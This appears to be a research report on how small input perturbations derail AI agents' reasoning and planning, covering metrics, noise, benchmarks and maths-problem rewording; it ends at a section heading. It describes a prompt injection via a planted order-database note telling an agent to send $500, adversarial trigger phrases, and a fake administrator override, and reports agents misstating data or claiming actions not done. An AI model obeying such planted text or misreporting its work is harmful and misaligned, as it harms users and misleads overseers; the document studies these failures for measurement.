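# How small input changes derail reasoning and planning in AI agents

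## Agents, plans and small changes to their inputs

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in a loop, choosing an action, reading the result and choosing again. Companies use agents to write software, serve customers and do office work. In such tasks each step depends on the ones before it, and a small change to the text the agent reads, perhaps an extra sentence or an out-of-date document, can turn a success into a failure. This is usually called brittleness, meaning a large change in behaviour or success that follows from a small change in the input. Researchers study it by making small deliberate changes, called perturbations, and comparing what the agent does with and without them.

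### How an agent works

A language model on its own only takes in text and produces text, and it has no memory between calls. To look something up or change anything, it must write a request, which a program around the model, called the scaffold, carries out. The scaffold also supplies the instructions, lists the available tools (functions such as a database lookup or a web search) and adds the results of each request to the text that the model reads next. A test score therefore reflects both the model and its scaffold. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) uses "scaffold" only for the instructions and tool descriptions and calls the part that runs the loop the "harness", while Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing, treats the two words as synonyms. This report uses "scaffold" for both parts.

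The loop took a now familiar form with Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, who had a model alternate between thoughts, actions and observations. An observation is text that arrives from outside, such as a customer's message or a database record. An action is a tool call or a reply. A thought is a piece of reasoning that changes nothing outside the model. In their notation, the agent at step *t* picks its action *a*ₜ on the basis of a context

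*c*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ),

that is, every observation and action so far. Thoughts join the context too. A stray sentence that enters at step 1 is therefore still part of the input at step 10, unless the scaffold trims it, and a mistaken thought at step 3 is part of the input at step 4. The full record of thoughts, actions and observations is the run's trajectory.

Chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer or action, is older than agents. Without actions, a model can't get outside information to correct this reasoning. Yao and colleagues sampled 50 failures of each method on questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. With chain of thought alone, 56% of the failures came from invented facts or reasoning. With search actions added, none did, but 23% came from searches that returned nothing useful, after which the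 model struggled to recover. That model is long obsolete, but the trade-off remains, because actions that bring in outside information also bring in whatever is wrong with it.

### What makes a task a planning task

*Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026) summarizes the standard description of a planning problem, which goes back to STRIPS, a program from 1971. A problem has a start state, which lists the facts that hold at the beginning, and a goal, which lists the facts that must hold at the end. Each action has preconditions (facts that must hold before it can be taken) and effects (facts that it makes true or false). A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the start state to the goal, with each action's preconditions met when it is taken. PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, is the standard formal language for describing planning problems.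 One file defines the types of object, the kinds of fact and the actions, and another defines the particular objects, the start state and the goal.

A refund fits the description. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates an online shop to test customer-service agents, with 1,000 orders, 15 tools and a written policy. Before the agent can return goods, the order's status must be "delivered", the agent must have identified the customer, and the customer must have agreed to the details. The money may go only to the original payment method or to a gift card the customer already has. The return changes the order's status from "delivered" to "return requested", so the agent cannot make a second return on the same order or correct a mistake in the first. The shop's software enforces some of its rules and leaves others to the agent.

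Classical planning also assumes that the planner sees the whole state and that only its own actions change it. But an agent in the shop sees the database only through tool calls, and the customer (played by a second language model) may phrase the same request differently each time. The agent has to piece the state together from text, and a perturbation to that text can do harm.

### One refund, run twice

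In two hypothetical runs, a customer of this shop wants to return a $54.04 water bottle that she bought with a credit card. Her profile also lists a PayPal account, but no gift card. We assume that the return tool checks only whether the refund account belongs to her. In the clean run, she just asks for the return. In the perturbed run, she adds, "I used PayPal for my other order and it came early." This sentence requests nothing, so the right result is still a refund to the credit card.

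| Step | Clean run | Perturbed run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finds the customer's profile by email: one credit card, one PayPal account | Same |
| 2 | Fetches the order: delivered, water bottle, $54.04, credit card | Same |
| 3 | Thought: the refund must go to the original payment method, the credit card | **Goes wrong here.** Thought: this customer uses PayPal, so the refund goes to PayPal |
| 4 | Lists the item, the amount and the card; the customer says yes | Lists the item, the amount and the PayPal account; the customer says yes |
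| 5 | Calls the return tool with the card; the status becomes "return requested" | Calls the return tool with PayPal; the status becomes "return requested" |

After step 3 of the perturbed run, the agent competently carries out a wrong idea. The confirmation at step 4 is meant to catch errors, but the customer has no reason to know the shop's refund rule, and no tool returns an error message. Someone reading the conversation might not notice the mistake. Yao and colleagues score runs in their shop by comparing the final database with the one correct version, and the perturbed run fails that test.

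Real trajectories go wrong in much the same way. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to calculate how much value an acquisition adds to the buyer. The formula is (*X* − *Y*) × *Z*, where *X* is the buyer's own trading multiple (its market value relative to its earnings), *Y* is the multiple it pays and *Z* is the target's earnings. The researchers deleted *X*, which was 17.1, from the notes of an earlier conversation, but left it in two places in a slide deck the agent could open. The agent searched the deck only for the earnings figure, dropped *X* from the formula and reported 4.5 × 466 = 2,097 million dollars, which is the price of the acquisition. The right answer was 5,871.6 million dollars.

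Measuring brittleness requires many runs, not just one pair, because the same agent can behave differently on identical input, as Anthropic points out.

### Origins in images and short texts

The phenomenon first drew attention in image classifiers, networks that name what is in a picture. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) made a network mislabel images by changing them in ways that people can hardly see. They searched for the changes that raised the network's error most, and the same changes could also fool a second network trained on different images. Inputs altered this way are called adversarial examples. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates them with two pictures of a panda that look identical to a person, only one of which the network labels correctly. *Explaining and Harnessing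 Adversarial Examples* (2014) reduced the computation needed to find such changes. Its method calculates which direction of change in each pixel would raise the error, then moves every pixel in its direction by the same tiny amount. One network misclassified 89.4% of the resulting images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) showed that adding a single fixed pattern to almost any photograph could change its label.

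*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017) extended this work to language by adding a distracting sentence to the Wikipedia paragraphs of a reading test. Across sixteen models, the average F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, fell from 75% to 36%. The PayPal sentence descends from those distractors. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) found short strings of words that work in front of almost any input, as the fixed pattern does for images. Adding the words "zoning tapping fiennes" before positive film reviews cut one model's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. Finding the triggers required access to the inner workings of one model, but they also worked on others.

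Each of these systems gave one answer to one input, and their scores are not evidence about the agents of 2026. Agent research took its experimental method and a way of stating the problem from work on these earlier systems.

### Defining a perturbation

That statement comes from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). For each input *x*, the researcher fixes in advance a set of allowed changes. *D*(*x*) is the set of all inputs those changes can produce, and a perturbed input *x*′ is any member of *D*(*x*). For images the set is easy to describe, for instance as every picture in which no pixel differs from the original by more than some small amount.

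Text has no such measure. The smallest possible edit is a whole character or word, and inserting "not" can reverse an instruction. For an agent, *D*(*x*) is therefore a list of permitted edits and a check that the task is still intact. Xu and colleagues allow edits to one input at a time, which can be the user's request, the written procedures, the context from earlier conversation or the tool descriptions. An edit may remove needed information, add irrelevant information or insert something false. A separate language model then rejects the edit if it changed anything else, altered the goal, made the right result unreachable or stopped the task from running. Without that check, a failure might be due to a spoiled task rather than a brittle agent.

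A meaning-preserving perturbation keeps the task and its correct answer the same and takes nothing away from the agent. Examples are a paraphrase, a new layout and the PayPal sentence. A fault perturbation removes or falsifies information but leaves some way to complete the task. In the shop, the order lookup might come back without the payment method, which the agent could recover by repeating the call. Xu and colleagues give the example of an outdated policy document that leads an agent to approve a refund that the current rules forbid. That test is fair only if the agent can find the current rules.

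An agent's performance on harmless input changes is a poor guide to its performance on faults, because the two call for opposite behaviour. The agent should ignore a harmless sentence, but when a record is missing or false it should notice, check and perhaps ask. An agent that ignores every oddity will therefore do well on paraphrases and badly on faults.

There is some evidence that disturbing tools' results harms agents more than disturbing users' messages. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentNoiseBench*, tested the two separately across 24 models. Disturbed tool results typically lowered performance by 20% to 30%, and disturbed messages by around 10%. They suggest, plausibly, that a model can repair a clumsy request from its general knowledge of language, but cannot work out a fact that only the tool could have supplied. However, the comparison is not clean, because the disturbed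 messages include contradictory instructions, which hardly preserve the meaning of the request and which did the most damage on the user's side.

Testers must also choose whether to draw *x*′ from *D*(*x*) at random or search for the worst one. If *s*(*x*′) is the agent's chance of success on *x*′, a random test estimates the average of *s* over the set, and a worst-case test looks for its minimum. These can differ widely. Suppose a request has 1,000 permitted rewordings, and an agent always fails on five of them and never on the rest. Its average success rate is 99.5%, but its worst case is zero. A tester who tries twenty rewordings at random has only about a one-in-ten chance of seeing any failure, while an attacker needs to find just one. A bad worst-case result, in turn, doesn't show that the agent will often fail in ordinary use, because the rewording that causes the failure may be one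 that no customer would ever type.

Worst-case results also depend on the search that produced them. Wang and colleagues tuned their disturbances to harm one strong reference model as much as possible while keeping the tasks solvable, then applied the same recipe to every model. This makes the comparison fair, but another model could score lower if the disturbances were tuned against it.

Results may not carry over from one set of tasks to another, even when the same perturbation scheme is used. Xu and colleagues found that the model Kimi-K3 lost 2.5% of its clean score on banking, consulting and legal tasks, but 28.1% on tasks that involved working across everyday software. The individual figures are rough because each set had only 25 tasks. But the rankings of the ten models they tested were almost independent between the two sets, which makes it doubtful that models have a general robustness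 that one benchmark could measure.

### How this differs from prompt injection

In prompt injection, someone plants new instructions in material that the agent will read, such as a note in the shop's order database with an instruction to send $500 to a stranger's account. The agent fails by obeying the wrong party. AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark that Xu and colleagues discuss, tests agents against such attacks in data their tools fetch. In the PayPal run, the customer wanted the same refund as before and nobody asked for anything else. A filter that removed every command from incoming data would stop the planted note but not the PayPal sentence.

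An attacker can use a perturbation that contains no instruction, as the trigger phrases of Wallace and colleagues demonstrate, so malice does not distinguish perturbations from injected instructions. The outdated policy document is harder to classify because it consists of instructions, and the agent does wrong by following them. It still counts as a perturbation because the shop wrote it in good faith for the same job, and the agent's task is still to handle the refund under the current rules.

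## Measuring brittleness

An agent can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next, so measuring brittleness requires running both the clean and the perturbed versions repeatedly and choosing the score carefully.

### A sound experiment, step by step

In *A Jagged Frontier*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested whether coding agents can still fix a bug after the surrounding code changes in form but not in behaviour. Their experiment is a good model to follow. They began with 54 bug reports from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, two benchmarks in which an agent must edit a real code base until a fixed set of tests passes. The agent should be able to solve the chosen tasks at least some of the time, since no perturbation can lower a score of zero.

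The next step is to make a change and hold everything else fixed. The researchers wrote 14 kinds of rewrite, such as swapping the two branches of an if/else statement, renaming variables or adding code that never runs. Each perturbed version, or variant, combined three kinds at random places, so the results apply to these rewrites as a group rather than to any single kind.

The researchers then checked that the rewrites left the task intact. They applied each rewrite wherever it fitted in three large projects and ran the projects' own tests, about 43,000 in all. Every test gave the same result as before. They also left the test files unchanged so that the definition of success stayed the same. Unexpectedly, agents often noticed when a variant contained too many decoys and restored the old code, so the researchers capped the number of decoys.

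After that, the agent attempts both versions with the same model, scaffold and settings, starting from a fresh environment each time, and the tester repeats both. Mahmud and colleagues ran each task 20 times clean and once on each of 20 variants. They had a mathematical reason for not running fewer variants several times each. Suppose a tester can afford *R* perturbed runs per task and spends *K* of them on each variant. Let σ² be the variance of the agent's chance of success from one variant to another, and ν the average variance between runs on the same variant. The estimated average success rate then has variance

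(*K*σ² + ν) / *R*,

which is smallest when *K* = 1. With 20 runs, σ² = 0.04 and ν = 0.12, the typical error is about 9 points at one run per variant and about 13 points at five. But a single run can't show which variants are the harmful ones, so a tester who wants the worst case has to repeat them.

Finally, the tester compares the two versions task by task and averages the differences. Mahmud and colleagues did this for 16 combinations of model, scaffold and task collection. Success fell in 13 of them, by at most 6.7 percentage points. Six of these falls were statistically significant at the usual 95% level, where chance alone would produce about one. Three tasks accounted for roughly two thirds of the largest fall. The experiment could show very little about single tasks. Only 14 of 432 comparisons met the same standard, no more than chance could produce.

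The scaffold mattered as much as the model. On SWE-bench Verified, one Qwen model had the smallest drop of the four models tested with a simple scaffold (0.2 points) and the largest with a more elaborate one (5.5 points). A brittleness score therefore describes a particular combination of model, scaffold and tasks.

### Scores for a single pair of runs

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks once clean and once perturbed, with these results:

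| | Perturbed run succeeds | Perturbed run fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run succeeds | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| Clean run fails | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 72 | 28 | 100 |

Let *C* be the success rate on clean inputs and *P* the success rate on perturbed inputs. The simplest score is the drop, *C* − *P*, which here is 80 − 72 = 8 percentage points. It equals the 12 tasks that flipped to failure minus the 4 that flipped to success. The score would be zero if a perturbation broke 20 tasks and repaired 20 others.

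Relative degradation, (*C* − *P*)/*C*, is the share of the clean score that the agent lost, here 8/80 = 10%. Xu and colleagues use it to compare two benchmarks because only one of them gives partial credit. The measure can make a weak agent look much more brittle than a strong one even when both lose five tasks in a hundred. A fall from 10% to 5% is a relative degradation of 50%, while a fall from 90% to 85% is one of less than 6%.

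The inconsistency rate counts every changed answer. Zhang and Guo (2026), in *AgentDiff*, define it as

(1/*N*) Σᵢ **1**[*a*ᵢ′ ≠ *a*ᵢ],

where *N* is the number of tasks, *a*ᵢ is the agent's answer to task *i* on the clean run, *a*ᵢ′ is its answer on the perturbed run, and the bracket counts 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. In the example success changes on 16 tasks, so the rate is at least 16%. It could be as high as 32%, because on the 16 tasks that failed both times the agent may have given two different wrong answers. The rate takes no account of correctness. An agent that always gives the same wrong answer has a perfect rate of zero, and tasks that the perturbation happens to repair count against the agent.

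All three scores also leave out the extra effort that a perturbation can cause. On SWE-bench Verified tasks that the agents solved in both the original and perturbed versions, Mahmud and colleagues found that the perturbed runs cost between 4% and 23% more.

### The noise floor

Suppose two clean runs of the same agent differ on 10 of the 100 tasks. This difference between repeated runs on identical input is the noise floor. The perturbation therefore accounts for about 6 of the 16 changes in the example.

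That subtraction gives only a rough estimate. If an agent succeeds at a task in half of clean runs and a fifth of perturbed ones, a clean run and a perturbed run disagree half the time, just as two clean runs do. The success rate on this task falls by 30 points, but the expected number of changes stays the same. This is how a drop of 8 points can occur with only 6 extra changes. Chance flips go in both directions, so noise inflates the number of changes but does not, on average, lower the success rate.

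However, it can create one in a particular experiment. If the perturbation did nothing, each of the 16 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4 would turn up about 8% of the time. The drop of 8 points is therefore suggestive at best. The evidence would be even weaker if the clean and perturbed runs had used two different sets of 100 tasks, because the standard error of the drop (its typical error from chance) would be 6.0 points. Pairing reduces it to 3.9 points because differences in difficulty between tasks cancel out.

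To measure how much scores vary between identical runs, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three open-weight models in two scaffolds, at two settings each, ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Scores still varied at temperature zero, where a model should always pick its most probable next word, because rounding in parallel computation and the way servers group requests are not fixed. For agents like these, a drop of two or three points between one clean and one perturbed run is therefore well within the noise. None of the three was a frontier model, and an agent that solves nearly every task has less room to vary.

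They also calculated how many runs a tester needs for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between versions. With the typical standard deviation they found between runs, 1.5 points, detecting a 5-point difference takes 2 runs of each version, a 2-point difference takes 9, and a 1-point difference takes 36. These figures assume 500 tasks. With 50 similar tasks, the standard deviation would be about three times as large, and the tester would need about ten times as many runs.

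Researchers have estimated the floor in several ways. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) uses the standard deviation of three baseline runs, which helps, but three runs give only a very rough estimate of it. *Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the clean run 12 times in one experiment and used the majority result for each task as the baseline. This reduces noise in the baseline but not in the perturbed runs. If an agent succeeds on 80% of runs whatever the wording, the majority result will almost always be a success, and a single perturbed run will disagree with it about 20% of the time even though the perturbation has no effect.

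Raj and colleagues treat both sides alike in their test for trajectories. They take a measure *k* of how similar two trajectories are and compute

(average *k* between clean runs) + (average *k* between perturbed runs) − 2 × (average *k* between a clean and a perturbed run).

If the perturbation makes no difference, the three averages should be about equal and the result about zero, no matter how noisy the agent is. But the test for final results checks only whether agreement is below 100%, which randomness alone can cause.

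### Success on every variant

A company whose customers phrase the same request in five ways may want an agent that handles all five. For *k* variants of each task, this score is

(1/*N*) Σᵢ (*s*ᵢ₁ × *s*ᵢ₂ × … × *s*ᵢₖ),

where *s*ᵢⱼ is 1 if the agent succeeds on variant *j* of task *i* and 0 if it fails. One failure makes the whole product zero. If the agent passes each variant 90% of the time and the results are independent, it passes all five only 0.9⁵ = 59% of the time.

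Independence is a strong assumption. If the agent always solves the same 90 of the 100 tasks and never solves the other 10, it also passes each variant 90% of the time, but it passes all five variants on 90% of tasks. That share can be as low as 50% if the agent fails a different tenth of the tasks on each variant. Testers therefore have to measure the share of tasks passed on all five variants directly, because they can't work it out from the average.

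For repeated runs on identical input, researchers use pass^*k*, the chance that an agent succeeds on all of *k* runs. If the agent succeeds on *c* of *m* runs of a task, the estimate is C(*c*, *k*)/C(*m*, *k*), where C(*m*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *m*. With 8 successes in 10 runs and *k* = 5, that is 56/252, or 22%. Bjarnason and colleagues found that one agent solved 34.4% of tasks on an average run and 15.5% on all of five runs. If every task had the same 34.4% chance of success on each independent run, the second figure would be about 0.5%. It is much higher because the agent solved some tasks nearly every time and others almost never.

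This score falls or stays level as *k* grows, so scores for different values of *k* are not comparable. It also mixes brittleness with difficulty, since a task the agent can never solve counts the same as a task it fails on one wording out of five.

### Success with valid steps

In the online shop, where only the final database counts, an agent that refunds the right card without asking the customer to confirm would pass. A stricter score counts a success only if the procedure was valid too:

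(1/*N*) Σᵢ *s*ᵢ × *v*ᵢ,

where *v*ᵢ is 1 if every step that the tester checks in run *i* followed the rules, and 0 otherwise.

*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) applied such a score to GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on τ-bench, which covers an airline as well as the shop. The paper checked whether the agents obeyed policy, described it correctly, reported data accurately, did what they said they had done, respected the customer's wishes and answered every question. Depending on the model and domain, between 27% and 78% of the successes broke at least one requirement. Agents succeeded validly in all four runs on between 2% and 24% of tasks.

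These figures depend heavily on the judge, GPT-5, which was also one of the models under test. The score also penalizes a misstated policy as much as an unauthorized payment. But the underlying problem is real, and it matters for brittleness because a perturbation may lead an agent to skip a check without changing the final result, and that would not show up in any of the other scores.

### Brittlebench

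The best-known recent measurement, *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), tested models on single questions. It applied 15 perturbations to six multiple-choice tests in subjects such as general knowledge, logic and science. The perturbations were meant to preserve the meaning, and included typos, extra spaces, stray quotation marks around the prompt, added personas and paraphrases. *Brittlebench* tested GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and six open-weight models from the Llama and Qwen families.

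In the March 2026 version, the main result is that performance fell by as much as 12%, which probably means percentage points, since the paper's tables subtract one accuracy from another. That is an extreme case. Averaged over all perturbations and tests, Claude 4.5 Opus lost 1.5 points and GPT-5, with its reasoning set to a minimum, lost 4.0. Some pairs of perturbations had a much larger effect, lowering one small Qwen model's score on a general-knowledge test by about 45%.

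Among the six open-weight models, a single perturbation changed the ranking in 63% of cases. Some of these models were nearly tied before any perturbation. When the prompt included worked examples, the average clean scores of two Qwen models differed by only 0.01 points, so almost any disturbance could swap them. The result is a good reason to distrust small gaps on leaderboards, but it does not mean that a perturbation often puts a weak model ahead of a strong one.

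Romanou and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation in a model's results comes from wording. Let *Y*ᵢⱼ be 1 if the model answers question *i* correctly under wording *j*, and 0 otherwise. The total variance splits exactly into two parts:

Var(*Y*) = Varᵢ(average of *Y*ᵢⱼ over *j*) + averageᵢ(Varⱼ(*Y*ᵢⱼ)).

The first part is large when some questions are consistently harder than others, and the second is large when results for the same question change with its wording. The second part made up about half of the total for most open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones.

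These shares measure how much of the variance in a model's results comes from wording, not how much accuracy the model loses. A model that answers every question correctly under 95% of wordings, with its errors spread evenly, would have a share of 100% because all of its variance comes from wording, yet it would be right 95% of the time. The formula assumes that a model always gives the same result on the same prompt. That holds for the open-weight models, because the researchers read off the probabilities these models assign to each option. It is less certain for the commercial models, which had to generate an answer, and any randomness in that step would count as brittleness.

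One experiment tested whether reasoning helps by having Claude 4.5 Opus answer the six tests with and without a chain of thought, under typos, deleted function words and extra spaces. Reasoning corrected 2.4 times as many answers as it spoiled, but it cut the points lost to perturbations only from 2.79 to 2.38. The perturbations also made the reasoning worse, as judged by GPT-5, and better reasoning was associated with more correct answers. Romanou and colleagues conclude that reasoning protects a model only if the reasoning stays intact. That is plausible but not proved, because hard questions could cause both poor reasoning and wrong answers.

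### Two wider measures of reliability

Agents in daily use face random variation between runs, rewording and tool faults together. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) combines these in one function, *R*(*k*, ε, λ), the share of tasks on which an agent succeeds in all of *k* runs when rewording has strength ε and tool faults have strength λ. A program checks the final state, for example whether the right passenger has a confirmed seat, so any sequence of actions that reaches that state counts as a success.

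The experiment is much smaller than the framework, with 20 tasks, two runs per setting and two models from 2024, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9% without rewording to 88.1% at the stronger of two rewording levels. That is 14 more failures in 160 runs, all on the same 20 tasks. The stronger level mixes synonyms, reordering, irrelevant text, paraphrases and instructions that the user corrects midway, so the drop can't be attributed to any one of them.

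The most systematic set of measures comes from Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They define twelve, in four groups: consistency between runs, robustness to perturbations, predictability (whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results) and safety. For consistency of results, they run each task several times, compute the success rate *p* and average (2*p* − 1)² over the tasks. An agent that succeeds on all of five runs scores 1 on that task, and so does an agent that fails on all five. Four successes out of five give 0.36. Their robustness measures are ratios with a ceiling:

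*R* = min(*P*/*C*, 1).

Below the ceiling, this is 1 minus the relative degradation. An agent that does better under perturbation still scores 1, so chance alone pushes the average slightly below 1 because lucky runs can't offset unlucky ones.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The tasks came from τ-bench and from GAIA, a test of general assistance with web browsing and files. They ran each model five times on each task and on five paraphrases of it, and separately tested the models with tool faults and changed data formats. Accuracy rose considerably over the two years, but overall reliability improved only moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The τ-bench results come from only 26 tasks, so each task counts for almost four percentage points. Most models handled tool faults and new formats well.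 They differed much more in how they handled paraphrases, and the newest models were generally modestly better at this. Wang and colleagues found tool disturbances more damaging, but they had tuned theirs to be damaging.

### Common errors

Language models often write the perturbations, and they may change a task without anyone noticing. In the 100-task example, four paraphrases that accidentally changed the right answer could account for half of the 8-point drop. Zhang and Guo had one small model write paraphrases and another small model check them, so some altered questions may have passed the check and counted as inconsistency. Romanou and colleagues measured the similarity between numerical representations of the original and perturbed texts, but these scores can stay high when a single "not" reverses the meaning. For the paraphrases, they added checks by people and a language model.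 Paraphrasing may also make questions easier. Several of the models they tested did slightly better on paraphrased questions, possibly because a language model had put the questions into more standard wording.

The original tasks can also contain errors, so an agent that fails one may have done nothing wrong. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

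A score of zero may also have little to do with reasoning. If a reworded request triggers a model's safety training and it refuses, a simple grader gives it the same zero as a bad plan. Faulty formatting has the same effect. When Raj and colleagues asked for tool calls in XML instead of JSON, two common formats for structured data, one agent's accuracy fell almost to zero. It wrote XML with mismatched tags and missing brackets, while identical calls worked in JSON. That is a serious failure in practice, but it isn't evidence of poor planning. Testers should count refusals, malformed output and timeouts separately. Leaving these runs out can hide damage if the perturbation made the agent crash.

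Small task sets and single runs make brittleness even harder to measure. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), one agent scored 73.3% on 15 tasks and 86.7% when it repeated them under identical settings, a difference of two tasks. Gupta concludes that limiting how often an agent can call a tool does more harm than a mixture of faults, based only on 75 successes in 80 runs with the limits and 77 in 80 with the mixture.

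Many writers confuse percentages with percentage points. Gupta calls the fall from 96.9% to 88.1% a decline of 8.8%, but it is a decline of 8.8 percentage points, or 9% of the clean score. The two figures are close only because the clean score is near 100%. An agent that falls from 20% to 11.2% also loses 8.8 points, but that is 44% of its clean score. Romanou and colleagues made a different mistake. They described the benefit of reasoning, 0.41 points, as a 17% reduction in the loss, but it is 15% of the original loss of 2.79 points.

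## Rewording and irrelevant text in reasoning problems

Brittleness in multi-step reasoning is easiest to study in written maths and logic problems, because the model needs no tools, its environment doesn't change while it works, and a program can check the answer. If a model reliably solves a problem but reliably fails a reworded version, the cause must lie in how it read the text or reasoned about it.

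### Ways to change a problem

An invented example shows the most common changes.

| Change | Text | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | A baker makes 4 trays of 12 rolls and sells 30 rolls. How many rolls are left? | 18 |
| Paraphrase | A baker fills 4 trays with 12 rolls each. Customers buy 30 of them. How many remain? | 18 |
| New names and numbers | A potter fills 5 shelves with 9 cups each and sells 20 cups. How many cups are left? | 25 |
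| Reordered premises | A baker sold 30 rolls today. She had made 4 trays of 12. How many rolls are left? | 18 |
| Irrelevant sentence | The original, plus: "The café next door sells 25 sandwiches." | 18 |
| Clause that seems relevant | The original, plus: "Five of the rolls are smaller than the others." | 18 |
| Distorted layout | left? are rolls many How rolls. 30 sells and rolls 12 of trays 4 makes baker A | 18 |

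New numbers can expose a model that has memorized the old answer. Reordering can expose one that relies on the facts appearing in the order they are used, and the smaller rolls can expose one that puts every number into the calculation. The potter's problem has a different answer, so it is not strictly a meaning-preserving perturbation, but the method is the same and the tester can work out the new answer.

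The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) treats a drop in accuracy after a change to an unimportant detail, such as a character's name, as a lack of robustness that a good benchmark score had hidden. The clause about smaller rolls is less clear evidence of this weakness. Subtracting the small rolls is a mistake, but an understandable one, because people who write maths problems seldom mention a number for no reason, and a reader might wonder whether those rolls were fit to sell.

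Testers can make some of these changes with fixed rules, but they usually use a language model to paraphrase. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026) used one to paraphrase, reorder, lengthen and shorten 19 problems in science, maths and economics. It ran each version only once, so its results can't separate the effect of a particular wording from random variation between runs.

### Results from before 2025

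*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) reviews the early work, much of which used GSM8K, a 2021 set of grade-school word problems. GSM-IC, from 2023, added irrelevant sentences to the problems, and these easily distracted the models of the time. In 2024, researchers shuffled the premises of deductive problems, where order makes no logical difference, and accuracy fell by over 30%. They also made R-GSM, a reordered version of GSM8K problems. On one task, changing only the format moved accuracy by as much as 76 points.

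The best-known result came from GSM-Symbolic, also from 2024. The paper turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates from which a program could generate new versions. Adding a single clause that seemed relevant but had no bearing on the answer reduced accuracy by up to 65%. Many people took this as evidence that language models matched patterns instead of reasoning. Memorization was probably also a factor, since researchers who retested models on newly written problems attributed some of the loss in accuracy to it.

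### Newer models on the same problems

Golsefid used the 100 problems behind GSM-Symbolic to test four models. OpenAI's o4-mini is a reasoning model from 2025, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash is a general-purpose model from the same year. GPT-4o mini is an older OpenAI model, and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini is small enough to run on a single computer. None is a frontier model of 2026, but the first two are much newer than the models in the early results.

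A language model generated altered versions of each problem at five levels of severity, and automatic checks rejected about a fifth of them, leaving 4,473 tests. For most kinds of change, severity depends on how much of the text differs from the original. The measure is

*w* = 1 − 2*M*/*T*,

where *M* is the number of characters that match in sequence and *T* is the combined length of the two texts. Golsefid then gives each model a "stability" score for each kind of change,

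Σᵢ *s*ᵢ*w*ᵢ / Σᵢ *w*ᵢ,

where *s*ᵢ is 1 if the model answers test *i* correctly and 0 if it does not. This is accuracy with extra weight on the most heavily altered texts. The results, as percentages, were:

| Change | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain accuracy) | 98.0 | 94.3 | 89.3 | 72.3 |
| Paraphrase | 96.5 | 91.7 | 86.7 | 68.5 |
| Typos and similar noise | 98.9 | 93.5 | 85.3 | 47.2 |
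| Layout | 98.5 | 94.6 | 81.2 | 73.2 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6 | 94.7 | 68.3 | 72.9 |
| Padding on the same topic | 99.0 | 93.4 | 64.8 | 77.6 |
| Conflicting instructions | 87.1 | 74.0 | 69.2 | 56.1 |

The first five changes shifted the scores of o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash by at most 2.6 points from the clean score, too small a difference to distinguish from chance with 100 source problems. GPT-4o mini lost over 20 points to irrelevant sentences and to padding, the same distraction effect seen earlier on GSM-IC. But Phi-4-mini, the weakest of the four models, lost no points to either, so a model's general ability doesn't fully predict how easily it is distracted.

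These results are encouraging about rewording, but they have limits. The severity measure counts characters, so a sentence about the weather scores the same as an equally long one containing a distracting number. Golsefid also did not search for the most harmful sentences, whereas CatAttack does. More importantly, every test in the table keeps the original numbers and answer. The problems have been public for years, so a model that had memorized the answers could pass without doing any arithmetic. The results therefore don't show whether newer models have overcome the weaknesses that GSM-Symbolic exposed by changing the numbers.

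All four models did worse when given conflicting instructions, which ranged from a mild suggestion of the wrong operation to a fake administrator's command overriding the task. The strongest resemble prompt injection. It isn't obvious that a model should ignore them, because they came in the same message as the problem, and a user is entitled to change a request.

Golsefid also wrote 389 unanswerable questions, where the model should point out the problem. An impossible version of the bakery problem would have the baker sell 60 of her 48 rolls. Models recognized missing information in 92% to 95% of cases, but Phi-4-mini recognized an impossible premise in only 47%, and the other three in 7% or 8%. Those three usually did the arithmetic anyway and returned a number. The prompt asked for a numerical answer, which may have encouraged this, although they still objected under the same prompt when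 a quantity was missing. GPT-4o mini graded all the responses, including its own, and nobody checked its grades against human ones, so the exact rates are uncertain.

Across all kinds of change, o4-mini's accuracy falls from 98% on the original problems to 65% at the highest severity level. Most of this fall comes from the impossible questions, which Golsefid put at that level, and not from rewording.

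### Small edits that change the method

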